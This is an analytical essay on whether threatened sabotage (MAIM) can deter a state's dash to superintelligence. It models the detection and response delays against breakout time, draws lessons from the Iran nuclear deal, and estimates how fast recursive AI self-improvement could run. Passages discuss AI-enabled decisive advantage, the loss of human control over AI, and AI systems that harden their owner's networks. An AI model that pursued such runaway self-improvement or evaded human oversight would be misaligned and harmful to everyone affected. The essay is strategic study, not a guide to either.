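# The timing condition for deterring a short AI breakout by sabotage

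## Why a sabotage threat has a deadline

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that far exceeds humans in nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it, but the major American AI companies say they are aiming for it or something close to it, and some strategists expect that the first state to have it will dominate the rest. A state that is behind in AI (the slower state) might therefore threaten to sabotage the project of a rival that could reach superintelligence first (the faster state). Such a threat can deter only if the slower state could notice the project, decide to act and interrupt the work before it succeeds. A dash is the faster state's attempt to reach a decisive AI advantage before rivals can respond.

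### Why a state might expect a decisive advantage

AI research is cognitive work, so an AI system that is good enough at it could help build a better one. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) describe a feedback loop that might follow, in which each generation of AI systems helps with the engineering and research that produce the next, and does so better than the one before. The loop could include the design and manufacture of AI chips as well as software. Because AI systems can copy themselves, they might soon outnumber human researchers.

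In an intelligence recursion, AI systems do all the research and development without humans, and each generation builds the next. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) distinguish this from current practice, in which AI assists human researchers, and they rest much of their case on the difference. Two critics, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, had pointed out that the United States and China are probably only months apart in AI, which seems too small a gap to be decisive. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion could widen the gap. They quote Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, on the possibility of doing a decade's research in a year. At that pace, a leader with a three-month head start would make two and a half years of progress, measured at the old speed, before the follower's own recursion began.

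Hendrycks and Khoja expect the lead to produce new weapons, but they put more weight on the ability to keep inventing and fielding them faster than anyone else. The gravest possibility is that the weaker side loses its means of nuclear retaliation. Rendall and colleagues report fears that a superintelligence could bring this about by finding that side's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or by designing a missile defence that lets nothing through.

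The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could thwart such schemes and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. Other sceptics note that brilliant ideas must still pass through procurement and production, or think that espionage would soon wipe out any lead. These objections concern the timing of the advantage as well as its size. If factories are the bottleneck, the advantage arrives later and the slower state has longer to act. But the objections may not calm governments. As Rendall and colleagues observe, an unjustified fear of a first strike can still make states quick to attack in a crisis, and a state considering sabotage needs only to believe that its rival is about to win.

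### The MAIM proposal

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025) builds a strategy on this expectation. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit; Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They call their strategy's central regime Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which rivals respond to any state's bid for sole AI dominance with preventive sabotage. They write that states that seek an AI monopoly and risk losing control of the result "must assume competitors will maim their project before it nears completion".

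The argument is that sole control of superintelligence would probably bring dominance, and that the major powers understand this and watch one another's progress. A power that sees a rival getting close will therefore act to disable the project, because otherwise it would live at the rival's mercy. Promises of good behaviour do not help. In Hendrycks and Khoja's example, Russia would take no comfort from an American assurance that a superintelligence was for peaceful use only.

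They also argue that sabotage is feasible. Frontier AI needs hardware worth billions of dollars, in data centres so large and hot that a state could not easily put them underground. Security at most AI companies is lax, and the supply chains for the best chips are fragile. A state could fix these weaknesses, but doing so would take time and money away from the race.

The available actions form an escalation ladder. A state starts with espionage, because it must know what it is attacking, then moves to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical strikes on data centres, and finally broader hostilities against assets unrelated to AI. *Refining MAIM* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), identifies two uses for this ladder. A milder attack gives the other side a chance to back down, and a state that doubts whether the milder attack will work can try it before something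 worse. Moving through these steps takes time.

MAIM is partly a forecast that states will be tempted to sabotage one another's projects whether or not anyone recommends it, and partly advice on making that temptation less dangerous. The advice is that states should tell each other which activities would provoke an attack, agree on inspections, avoid hardening their AI projects in ways that look like preparation for a dash, and build data centres far from cities. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the research organisation RAND objected that threats of sabotage are "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the bid for total dominance is the coercive act, and that the threat against it is self-defence.

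### Denial, punishment and the need to be in time

Deterrence makes an act less attractive, either by punishment, which harms the actor even if the act succeeds, or by denial, which makes the act likely to fail. The Royal Australian Navy's annotated bibliography (2025) traces the first definition of denial, "the capability to deny the other party any gains" from the act, to 1960. MIRI gives economic sanctions after an invasion as an example of punishment, and weapons for an ally who expects to be invaded as an example of denial. *Beyond deterrence* (2023) stresses that the power to deny, which such weapons provide, helps to stave off an attack and also affects the attacker's calculations beforehand.

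Nuclear deterrence in the Cold War relied heavily on the threat of punishment, and it took some engineering to keep that threat from depending on a quick response. Lawrence Freedman recounts in *The Evolution of Deterrence Strategy and Research* that RAND analysts showed in the mid-1950s that a well-designed first strike might destroy the victim's nuclear weapons and leave it unable to retaliate. The remedy was a second-strike capability, meaning forces that can survive the attack and still retaliate, above all missiles on submarines that are hard to find. A state with such forces can deter a first strike without being able to stop it or retaliate the same day, because the attacker knows that retaliation can come later.

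MAIM works mainly by denial. Hendrycks and Khoja say that it rests on preemption, unlike nuclear mutual assured destruction (MAD), which rests on retaliation. Rivals disrupt a project when they perceive an imminent threat, rather than waiting to be attacked. On their account, MAIM therefore does not need attribution, because the risk of sabotage can deter whether or not the victim would know who did it. But relying on preemption also means that sabotage has to come while there is still a project to interrupt. A strike on the data centre where a superintelligence was trained accomplishes little once its owner has copied the system elsewhere and put it to work on defence.

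A formula in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theoretic paper on the AI race, helps to show how much rides on this. Let V be the value of a successful nuclear first strike to the attacker, q the chance that it destroys the other side's arsenal before they can retaliate, C the damage from retaliation, and I a fixed cost of acting. The attacker breaks even when

qV − (1 − q)C − I = 0, or V = (I + (1 − q)C) / q.

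A state needs a larger prize to be tempted into a first strike when the damage would be greater or a clean strike is less likely. The paper's model of an AI race has no second strike, and a state that holds back does not make catastrophe less likely. How bad a catastrophe would be therefore does not affect the decision to go ahead.

Sabotage restores a penalty for trying, though a smaller one. The same formula applies to a dash if q is the chance of finishing before sabotage stops it, C is the loss of the project, and I is left out. The dash is then worthwhile whenever q is above C / (V + C). If nuclear retaliation would inflict a loss ten times the value of the prize, an attacker needs a 91% chance of success, but if sabotage would inflict a loss of only a tenth of the prize, the faster state needs just a 9% chance. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why MIRI warns that denial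 may be too weak a threat unless failure is all but certain. The RAND group similarly argues that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it might as well try.

Two considerations qualify this. Leaders are often risk-averse, and MIRI grants that a high probability of losing an enormous investment might put them off even when the expected value favours a gamble. Hendrycks and Khoja add that a threat that fails to deter can still slow the faster state, because protection against sabotage uses resources that would otherwise go into research. Neither consideration helps much if the faster state expects to finish first. Its chance of success, q, depends heavily on whether the slower state can act in time, but deterrence depends on the faster state's own estimate of q, so the threat won't deter it if it wrongly believes the slower state can't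 respond in time.

The top of the MAIM ladder includes punishment as well as denial, since attacks on assets unconnected with AI go beyond stopping the dash, and MIRI thinks the threat would probably need punishment to be strong enough. Adding punishment removes the deadline only if the slower state can still hurt the winner after a completed dash. If superintelligence has neutralised the slower state's nuclear forces, the threat to punish expires together with the threat to deny. If Fearon is right and those forces survive, punishment has no such deadline. But then the faster state has won something less than total dominance, and the slower state has less reason to risk a war to prevent it. The deadline is therefore tightest if the winner would gain total dominance, as the case for MAIM assumes.

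### Breakout and the red line

The term for the time available, "breakout time", comes from nuclear non-proliferation. There it means how long a state would need, once it decided to build a bomb, to produce enough weapons-grade material for one weapon. Other governments want that time to be longer than they would need to notice and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja invite the comparison by likening MAIM to American preemption of Iran's nuclear programme.

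For AI, breakout time runs from the start of the dash until the faster state holds an advantage that rivals cannot undo. Both the start and the end are harder to determine than in the nuclear case. Physics sets roughly how much fissile material a bomb requires, but nobody can say in advance what an AI system must be able to do to give its owner such an advantage. Sabotage may also become useless somewhat before the breakout is complete, for instance when the faster state has spread copies of its system over sites that the slower state cannot find. The point of no return is the last moment at which sabotage could still stop the dash.

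The start of the dash depends on the red line, the activity that the slower state has said or implied would bring sabotage. Hendrycks has proposed intelligence recursion as an example, with thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research. MIRI objects that this is about as late as a red line could come. The distance from acceptable use, such as AI that writes software by itself, to a cyberweapon that disables a nuclear arsenal might be very short. MIRI also expects "salami slicing", in which AI takes over research in increments so small that none looks like crossing a line.

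Freedman holds that deterrence works best with unambiguous red lines, established over time. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a vague line can deter too, since no cyberattack has brought down the American power grid even though Washington has never specified precisely what would trigger retaliation. That example is less reassuring for AI because a recursion inside a guarded data centre, unlike a blackout, is not obvious within minutes. Officials who are unsure whether the rival has crossed the line will spend part of their time to act arguing about it. An earlier line would give them more time. MIRI suggests limits on advanced chip fabrication or on the concentration of computing power in data centres, which are easier to monitor, and accepts that such limits would delay some of the benefits of advanced AI.

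### Four delays

Four things have to happen between the start of a dash and its interruption. The slower state's leaders must get evidence they regard as strong enough to consider acting on (the detection lag). They must then decide to order the sabotage (the decision delay). Their agencies must finish any preparation that remains when the order arrives (the preparation time). Finally, the operation, once started, must stop the dash (the execution time).

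In a hypothetical case, a company in the faster state, with its government's backing, hands its AI research over to AI systems on 1 March and sends most of its researchers home. Analysts in the slower state notice the empty offices and a change in the data centre's power use, but they have seen false alarms before. Their country's leaders take the signs seriously only on 20 April, after an informant confirms the handover. The leaders argue for fifteen days, partly over whether the rival would treat sabotage as an act of war, and order the attack on 5 May. The cyber unit has a plan but doesn't gain access to the data centre's cooling system until 30 May. The attack takes another five days to force a shutdown, on 4 June.

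The slower state's response took 95 days and ended with the shutdown on 4 June. If the point of no return was 10 June, this was six days early, but if it was 20 May, the sabotage came too late and only destroyed some expensive machinery. If the cyber unit had gained its access a year earlier, the shutdown would have come on about 10 May, in time for either date.

Critics such as MIRI and Jason Ross Arnold (*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, AI Frontiers, 2025) argue that a real recursion could finish before any rival identified it and reacted. MAIM's defenders reply that it would probably last long enough to give rivals "plenty of time to disrupt" it.

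## Stating the condition exactly

The slower state can stop a dash if its four delays add up to less than the usable window, which runs from the start of the dash to the point of no return:

D + A + P + E < N.

The table gives the limits of each term. Its last column uses the earlier example of a hypothetical company that handed its research over to AI systems on 1 March, with a point of no return on either 10 June or 20 May.

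| Symbol | Term | Runs from | Until | Days in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | Detection lag | start of the dash | leaders have evidence they regard as strong enough to consider acting | 50 |
| A | Decision delay | that evidence | the order to act | 15 |
| P | Preparation time | the order | the start of the operation | 25 |
| E | Execution time | the start of the operation | the interruption of the dash | 5 |
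| L | Response time | start of the dash | the interruption of the dash | 95 |
| N | Usable window | start of the dash | the point of no return | 101 or 80 |
| B | Breakout time | start of the dash | the faster state holds an advantage that rivals cannot undo | at least N |

Each day should count only once. If leaders refuse to consider acting until analysts have checked an informant's report, the weeks of checking count toward D, and the leaders' later argument about what to do counts toward A. E ends when the work stops, so an attack fails if it begins before the point of no return but takes effect after that point.

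In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of MIRI put the condition more briefly, writing that states must be able to detect and respond to dangerous AI development in less time than any one country needs to break out. They say stability depends on how well states can see into each other's projects, how well they can sabotage them, and how long a breakout takes. Visibility governs D, and the capacity for sabotage governs P and E. Neither covers A, although Barnett and Scher ask elsewhere whether leaders would order aggressive sabotage. A state with excellent intelligence and a cyberweapon ready for use can still fail if its leaders argue for too long.

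The simple sum assumes that each step waits for the one before. If the agencies start preparing as soon as the evidence arrives, while the leaders are still deliberating, only the longer of the two delays adds to the total:

D + max(A, P) + E < N.

In the example, this shortens the response to 80 days, which leaves ample time before 10 June but is just too late for 20 May. Once P is shorter than A, reducing P further doesn't help, and only a quicker decision would. If the agencies finish preparing before the dash begins, P drops out and the condition becomes D + A + E < N. The response then takes 70 days in the example.

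D can also be zero or negative. The faster state might buy far more chips than its existing services need, spread its data centres out, or suddenly tighten security around them. If such signs persuade the slower state's leaders 30 days before the faster state crosses the red line, D is −30, and the decision and the preparation can start before the dash. With enough warning, L also becomes negative, which means the slower state carries out a preventive attack on a project that has not yet crossed the line. Leaders who refuse to attack that early can still finish preparing and decide in advance what they would do, but they must find out that the rival has crossed the line before they carry out the operation.

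### The point of no return

The end of a breakout is hard to date. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford describes a decisive strategic advantage as a position in which even nuclear-armed adversaries could not mount significant resistance. Delaney adds in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that no discrete threshold for superintelligence marks this point, because it depends on the gap between the two sides' capabilities. A slower state therefore delays the end of its rival's breakout if it is also improving quickly.

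Sabotage may stop working long before then, once the faster state has spread copies of its model. How much the copies matter depends on how much computing power the remaining work needs. Barnett and Scher note that large training runs could be relatively easy to sabotage, whereas a small amount of further training on an existing model would be hard to notice or prevent. If the last stage of a breakout needs little computing power, the point of no return could come at the end of the last large training run, months before the breakout ends.

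The AI may also protect itself, or at least its owner. A system well short of superintelligence could still find and repair weaknesses in the faster state's networks. Mazarr makes a stronger version of this argument in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, as he did earlier with two RAND colleagues. He argues that a side that reaches superintelligence before its rival strikes will be able to prevent the strike, which in effect gives it "veto power" over the rival's threat. The faster state needs only a good enough defence to use this veto, and it may have one before it has the means to dominate anyone. It could get that defence sooner by putting its first capable systems to work on security, but this would take them away from research, so B would grow while N shrank.

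Such a veto might not arrive soon, because better software alone does not stop a missile. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge from a thousand incremental steps, unevenly across fields, with many of its advantages taking years to become tangible. On that view, the faster state would acquire its defences piecemeal, and N would be long. The veto argument is therefore strongest if the transition is sudden, which Mazarr thinks unlikely.

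So N can differ from one method of sabotage to another. A faster state might close its networks to intruders long before it could protect its power lines or the roofs of its data centres. The condition holds if there is at least one method that the slower state's leaders would order and could complete within that method's own window. Delaney, whose version of the escalation ladder runs from cyberattacks to nuclear detonations, thinks China's willingness to act falls steeply as the attacks escalate. The attacks that stay possible for longest may therefore also be the ones that leaders are slowest to order, or never order.

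### From being in time to deterring

Turning the earlier break-even calculation round shows how likely failure must look to the faster state before the threat deters it. Let q now be its own estimate of the chance that sabotage stops the dash, instead of the chance of finishing first. Let G be its gain if the dash succeeds and C its loss if sabotage stops it, both measured against what it would have had by holding back. The expected gain from a dash is (1 − q)G − qC, which is negative only if

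q > G / (G + C).

If G is nine times C, q has to exceed 0.9.

That figure is demanding because the slower state might never order the sabotage, might act too late, or might act in time and fail. Suppose the faster state sees a 90% chance that the order would come, a 90% chance that the response would then fit within the window, and a 90% chance that a timely operation would work. Its q is then only 73%. For q to reach 90%, each of the three probabilities would have to be about 97%.

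Delaney's own estimates are much lower. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone developed superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gives a 60% chance of Chinese attacks that delay American AI by at least six months. Multiplying the two gives 42%. These estimates are one analyst's judgements, and a six-month delay may not stop a dash. But if an American government accepted them and treated the delay as a stop, the threat would deter it only if C were at least about 1.4 times G. The government might put q even lower, since China has, as Delaney observes, issued many "final warnings" that came to little.

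Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr object that a state loses about as much by halting as by being sabotaged, which would mean that C is close to zero. If C is 1% of G, q must exceed 0.99. If C is zero, the faster state has nothing to lose by trying, even if sabotage is certain.

This is right if restraint means giving up the whole programme, but a red line at intelligence recursion, which Hendrycks and Khoja favour, is narrower and leaves safer methods open. A state that respected such a line would keep its data centres and commercial AI, both of which it could lose by crossing the line, so C is the value of what it could have kept. An earlier line, such as the limits on chips or computing power that MIRI suggests, would require a state to give up more, which raises G and lowers C by the same amount. If G is 9 and C is 1, moving half a unit from C to G raises the threshold from 0.9 to 0.95.

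A faster state that fears its rival will race anyway is in a similar position. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) describe the case for racing, which they reject, as a prisoner's dilemma in which a state does worst if it holds back while the other races. If the faster state sees its situation this way, restraint is worth little to it. C could even be negative, and then no threat against the project alone would be enough. They argue that racing carries catastrophic risks, including loss of control over the AI, and that the winner may not be able to dominate the losers. A government that accepted this would have a smaller G, so a weaker threat would deter it.

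Hendrycks and Khoja reply to the RAND group that a determined racer stands to lose more than the project, because the slower state could escalate step by step and the faster state would have to spend heavily on protection. Escalation adds to C. If the prospect of attacks on other assets raised C from 1 to 9, with G still at 9, the threshold would fall from 0.9 to 0.5. But escalation is also dangerous for the state that threatens it, and if the faster state thinks its rival would not carry it out, q falls too.

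The cost of protection deters a dash less than it appears to, because the faster state can choose not to protect its project. If it does protect the project, it bears the cost H whether or not sabotage succeeds, and the threshold becomes (G − H)/(G + C), or 0.8 in the original example with H at 1. A rational state accepts that cost only when it expects protection to reduce q by enough to justify it, so having the option cannot make a dash less attractive. The expense can still slow the dash, which helps with N, provided the protection doesn't lengthen E by more.

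### The one-year target in the Iran deal

The governments that negotiated the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran faced a similar problem, and they tried mainly to lengthen the breakout time. According to Brookings' *Deterring an Iranian Nuclear Breakout*, the Obama administration wanted to extend it from two or three months to at least a year. The negotiators had the advantage of being able to calculate the breakout time, at least roughly. *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015), published by the Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI), explains that the estimate depended on how many centrifuges of each type Iran had and how much low-enriched uranium it could feed into them to make the 25 kg or so of weapons-grade uranium needed for a bomb. By one calculation, 6,000 first-generation centrifuges and 500 kg of low-enriched uranium gave a breakout time of a year.

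The one-year figure was not fixed from the start. Robert Einhorn, a former State Department adviser on non-proliferation, had proposed a minimum of 6 to 12 months, according to *US Political Breakout Demand Could Derail Iran Nuclear Talks* (Common Dreams, 2014). *What Does a One Year "Breakout" Really Mean?* (Chin and Lincy, 2015) traces the one-year benchmark to a January 2014 interview with Gary Samore, who had recently left his post as the White House coordinator on weapons of mass destruction. Samore said a year's notice would give "more than enough time to destroy the facility." By October, Secretary of State John Kerry was describing a minimum of a year as the goal because it "gives us the opportunity to respond", but he did not mention force. The British foreign secretary later called the one-year minimum the negotiators' "key red line".

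The year had to be long enough for other governments to detect a violation, impose new sanctions and, if those failed, attack before Iran had enough material for a bomb. Brookings considered a year more than enough to exhaust diplomacy and economic pressure before resorting to force. The negotiators also tried to save time on the decision to reimpose sanctions. In April 2015, Deputy Secretary of State Antony Blinken said the deal would suspend sanctions rather than end them, so that they could snap back automatically after a violation (remarks collected in The Iran Primer).

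Critics doubted that the sequence would fit within the year. *The Iran Time Bomb*, a Washington Post article that the Bahraini research centre Derasat reprinted, argues that American intelligence agencies and nuclear laboratories might need months to be sure that Iran had broken the agreement. The International Atomic Energy Agency would then seek access to the suspect sites, and Iran could drag out the talks for months more. After that, the UN Security Council would have to agree on a response, and any new sanctions would take time to hurt. Much of the year would be gone before anyone had put serious pressure on Iran.

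A year would be ample time for a military response. FPRI estimates that the United States or Israel would need no more than a few weeks to bomb the enrichment plants. The physicist Robert Goldston, whom Chin and Lincy quote, thought it "illusory" that new sanctions could change Iran's mind within a year and called military action "the best bad option". The chairman's opening statement at a Senate Foreign Relations Committee hearing, *Dismantling Iran's Nuclear Weapons Program* (2014), also warned that a year's notice would probably leave only a military option. A one-year breakout time was therefore long enough for military action but too short for new sanctions to work, so a government could not judge whether it was adequate without deciding which response it meant to use.

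Other critics objected to the measure itself. Crisis Group pointed out that experts using the same numbers calculated different breakout times, and that one bomb is not a deterrent. If Iran needed to test one weapon and keep another, it would need twice the material. Thielmann (2014), of the Arms Control Association, also found the definition too narrow and proposed that negotiators consider "effective breakout" as well, meaning the time Iran would need to build a credible arsenal. The official figure was too short if Iran needed a second weapon or a credible arsenal.

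On others it was too long. It covered only the facilities Iran had declared, and Acton (2014), in *Who Cares about an Iranian Nuclear Breakout?*, warned that a "sneak-out" was the greater worry. The start of a breakout could also be unclear. FPRI cites a warning that Iran might begin by feigning trouble at a conversion plant or delays in shipping its uranium abroad, to build up its stock before anyone was sure it had broken the agreement.

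The underground enrichment plant at Fordow shows that the usable window can be much shorter than the breakout time. FPRI quotes an estimate that 3,000 first-generation centrifuges there would take about a year to produce material for a bomb from natural uranium, and less if they started with enriched uranium. But the plant might survive air strikes, so the best time to stop such an attempt would be while Iran was still moving equipment in. N would end when the centrifuges were safely underground, perhaps many months before B. FPRI adds that other governments would hardly see moving equipment as a reason for war.

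FPRI also questions whether more time always deters better. If a breakout is so short that force is the only possible response, Iran may be more afraid to begin than if it expects months of bargaining. In the terms used here, a longer window may raise the chance of a timely response while lowering the C that Iran expects. Goldenberg (2015), in *The Key to a Nuclear Agreement with Iran?*, notes that Iran had been within a year of having the material for a bomb since Obama took office and had not tried to build one. He attributes this to the "window of vulnerability" during the final enrichment steps. This is some evidence that a short breakout can be deterred, though Iran may have held back for other reasons. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* stresses that breakout time measures what a state can do, not what it intends.

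## Estimating how long a breakout would take

The length of a breakout depends on how much progress the faster state still has to make when it crosses the red line, and on how quickly automated research can make it. A convenient unit is a year of ordinary progress, meaning what the field achieved in a year before the dash. If the faster state needs Y such years and automation multiplies the pace by s, then

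B = Y / s.

If a decisive advantage is five years of ordinary progress away, a tenfold speed-up would cut that to six months, and a fiftyfold speed-up to about five weeks. The remark by Altman that Hendrycks and Khoja quote also mentions doing a decade's research in a month, a 120-fold speed-up that would cut the five years to fifteen days.

The length of a breakout depends as much on where it is taken to start as on how fast research goes. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecasting model, treats the full automation of coding and superintelligence as separate milestones. A slower state that drew its red line at automated coding would start counting earlier than one that drew it at an intelligence recursion. Research would go more slowly in that early stretch because people would still do part of it, so an estimate should divide the years of ordinary progress in each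 stretch by that stretch's speed-up. If the early stretch covers two years of ordinary progress at double speed, it adds a year to the six months above.

Both inputs are guesses. Nobody has observed a recursion, so estimates of s are based on AI that assists human researchers. It is also unknown how much more progress it would take to get from a system that can do AI research by itself to superintelligence.

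### What the division leaves out

Dividing Y by s assumes that automation speeds up every source of past progress, but much of that progress came from adding chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that the computing power used in training grew four- to fivefold a year, while better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given capability to about a third each year. Together, these gains equalled a 12- to 15-fold annual increase in computing power.

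The faster state can't add many chips during a breakout of a few months. The world's stock of chips doubles about every seven months, and only part of it is within one state's reach. Better algorithms would have to make up the difference. If algorithms improve threefold a year, it takes about 2.4 years of algorithmic progress to match one ordinary year of AI progress. The example's five years of progress would then take about twelve years of algorithmic progress, so a tenfold speed-up in algorithmic research gives a breakout of 14 months rather than six. One estimate puts algorithmic progress at tenfold a year, which would shorten the breakout to about ten months.

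Some algorithmic gains may also depend on having more chips. Gundlach and colleagues, whose work Cunningham and colleagues use, argue that algorithms for the main stage of training improved 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. In the extreme case, better algorithms would eventually stop helping unless computing power also grew.

Experiments are another constraint, because an AI that thinks fifty times faster than a person doesn't get results out of a data centre fifty times sooner. By one estimate, about 90% of the computing power that OpenAI spent on research and development in 2024 went on experiments, and only 10% on final training runs. If a tenth of the work stays at the old pace, then

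B = Y × (0.1 + 0.9/s).

At fiftyfold speed, the five years now take seven months instead of five weeks, and no speed-up can bring the total below six months. AI researchers might get round this limit by choosing better experiments or learning more from small ones. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate how far research labour can substitute for experiments, but their results were inconclusive.

The table shows how much either constraint changes the answer when Y is five years.

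| Speed-up | Simple division | No new chips | A tenth of the work at the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 12 months | 28 months | 17 months |
| 10 times | 6 months | 14 months | 11 months |
| 50 times | 5 weeks | 12 weeks | 7 months |

Ideas also become harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues assume that research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year, which suggests that the field has needed ever more effort to sustain a steady pace of progress. In a simple model with this property, the pace is proportional to research effort divided by the efficiency already achieved. If a state multiplied its effort by ten and then held it constant because it had no new chips, it would start at ten times the old pace but return to the old pace once its algorithms were ten times as efficient. Reaching that efficiency would take about ten months, compared with two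 and a half months at a steady tenfold pace.

Effort might not stay constant, since every improvement in the AI also improves the researchers, so the pace could rise during the dash. Suppose the first year's worth of progress takes three months and each further year's worth takes half as long as the one before. A slower state that extrapolated from the first three months would expect the five years' worth of progress to take fifteen months, but it would take less than six.

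### Whether the acceleration would sustain itself

The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine more intelligent than any human could design even better machines, so that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. Cunningham and colleagues show that the feedback loop may slow down instead, even if AI does all the research, because further gains may get harder to find faster than the AI improves. Progress accelerates without more people or chips only if

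r × h × k > 1.

Here r is the percentage by which algorithmic efficiency grows when research effort grows by 1%. h is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. k converts gains in efficiency into points on that index.

Cunningham and colleagues set r at 1 and k at 6.5. With that k, tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about seven points. For the next tripling to come as quickly, those seven points have to roughly triple research effort, which is about 15% more effort per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive.

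Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure at about 9% per point. In a survey that Anthropic published in April 2026, its technical staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues assume the gain was about zero in February 2025 and spread the fourfold increase over the 16 points Claude gained between then and Opus 4.8. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, surveyed a wider group of technical workers, who reported being between 1.4 and 2 times as productive. That would mean only 2 to 4% per point.

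But 9% is an average, and the effect was probably rising over the period. If each of the first eight points raised productivity by only 3%, each of the last eight must have raised it by about 15% for the total to reach a factor of four. The loop would then already be close to sustaining itself, although this conclusion also relies on the doubtful survey. Cunningham and colleagues do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

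The laboratories' other figures for 2026 also show an upward trend without settling how strong the loop is:

- Anthropic reported that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Lines of code measure output, which can grow much faster than research results.
- When Anthropic compared Claude's choices in AI research with those of human researchers, Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025.
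- OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing power spent on running AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. This shows that its researchers find the systems useful, but Cunningham and colleagues think spending on such use is probably still small beside salaries and experiments.

Tests of AI systems working alone give mixed results. Models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, but they often fail at complex debugging. Autonomous work on algorithms may also run out of easy improvements quickly. All the productivity figures describe AI working with people, so they don't measure how fast AI would do research alone.

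A loop that falls short of the condition could still produce a short breakout if automation raised research effort far enough in one go. In the simple model above, a hundredfold rise would bring the tenfold gain in efficiency within a month. If the faster state needed little more than that, the slowdown that followed wouldn't matter.

Even a loop that meets the condition may not carry the faster state all the way to superintelligence. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", because AI will be better at improving some parts of the process than others. If the code that runs on the chips is already 50% efficient, for example, perfecting it can only double the speed. Once AI has improved the easy parts, progress slows to the rate at which it can improve the harder ones. A spurt could therefore look like the start of a breakout and then stall. If the slower state had already attacked,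 it would have risked a war over a spurt that was about to end anyway.

### Days, months or years

In MIRI's critique of MAIM, David Abecassis warned that a recursion could outrun any response. Hendrycks and Khoja took him to mean days to weeks, but he gives no figure and attributes the possibility to others. His case is strongest if little progress remains to be made when the line is crossed. AI would speed up research gradually before any recursion, so the faster state might already have made much of that progress. Developers can also improve a finished model considerably with further training and better software around it, which takes far less time than training a new one. If only one year of ordinary progress remained, a fiftyfold speed-up would complete it in about a week.

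Research on how far AI software could improve also allows for a very fast breakout. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Davidson and Houlden (2025) simulated such an explosion many times under different assumptions. They assumed an upper limit on the efficiency of AI software, based partly on interviews about how far it might surpass the human brain. In a reply to a reader, the author called these estimates especially speculative and agreed it was fair to say that the range should be much wider, with more weight on "really dramatic intelligence explosions". A higher limit matters most for large leaps, because AI could improve itself further before progress slowed.

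Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the time from a recursion to superintelligence at months to years. Several other forecasts fit this. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, has superhuman coding, automated AI research and superintelligence arriving within months of one another. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which Abecassis wrote with Scher and colleagues, puts the same process at "months or a few years". So Abecassis and the defenders of MAIM may disagree less about the most likely length than about whether a government can safely ignore the shorter ones.

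The best argument that a breakout would take months or longer is that chips, experiments and training runs don't speed up just because the researchers do. Either constraint in the table above at least doubles a five-week breakout. But MAIM's defenders can't argue for a very long breakout, because they need to explain why a lead of a few months would matter. For that they need something like Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that a developer might gain an overwhelming advantage "only shortly after" starting machine-speed research. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A recursion that took three years would give such a rival ample time to start its own, so a long breakout is less likely to end in a decisive advantage.

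Forecasts of when a breakout could begin are separate from estimates of how long it would take. The AI Futures Project now expects the full automation of coding about three to five years later than it did in the model behind *AI 2027*, largely because it expects AI to speed up research less before that point. A later start gives the slower state more time to prepare, but it doesn't by itself make the breakout longer.

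Mazarr expects progress to be gradual and uneven, so he doubts that there will be a single breakout to measure. He thinks superintelligence will require approaches beyond today's language models, and that it may at first make little difference in some fields. In fields such as biology and strategic decision-making, so many causes interact and chance plays such a large part that far greater intelligence may not bring proportionately better results. If he is right, "no single moment will offer a potential to impose absolute hegemony", and the slower state would face a series of limited setbacks, none of which would seem worth a war.

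Mazarr's argument is weaker on speed than on unevenness, because a thousand small steps could still fit into a few months if AI took each one quickly. Unevenness may not protect the slower state either. Cunningham and colleagues think acceleration is most likely in software, mathematics and other fields where a computer can check the results, and this could bring powerful cyberweapons early even if biology and manufacturing lagged behind. Mazarr accepts that he would have to change his view if a single profound threshold appeared.

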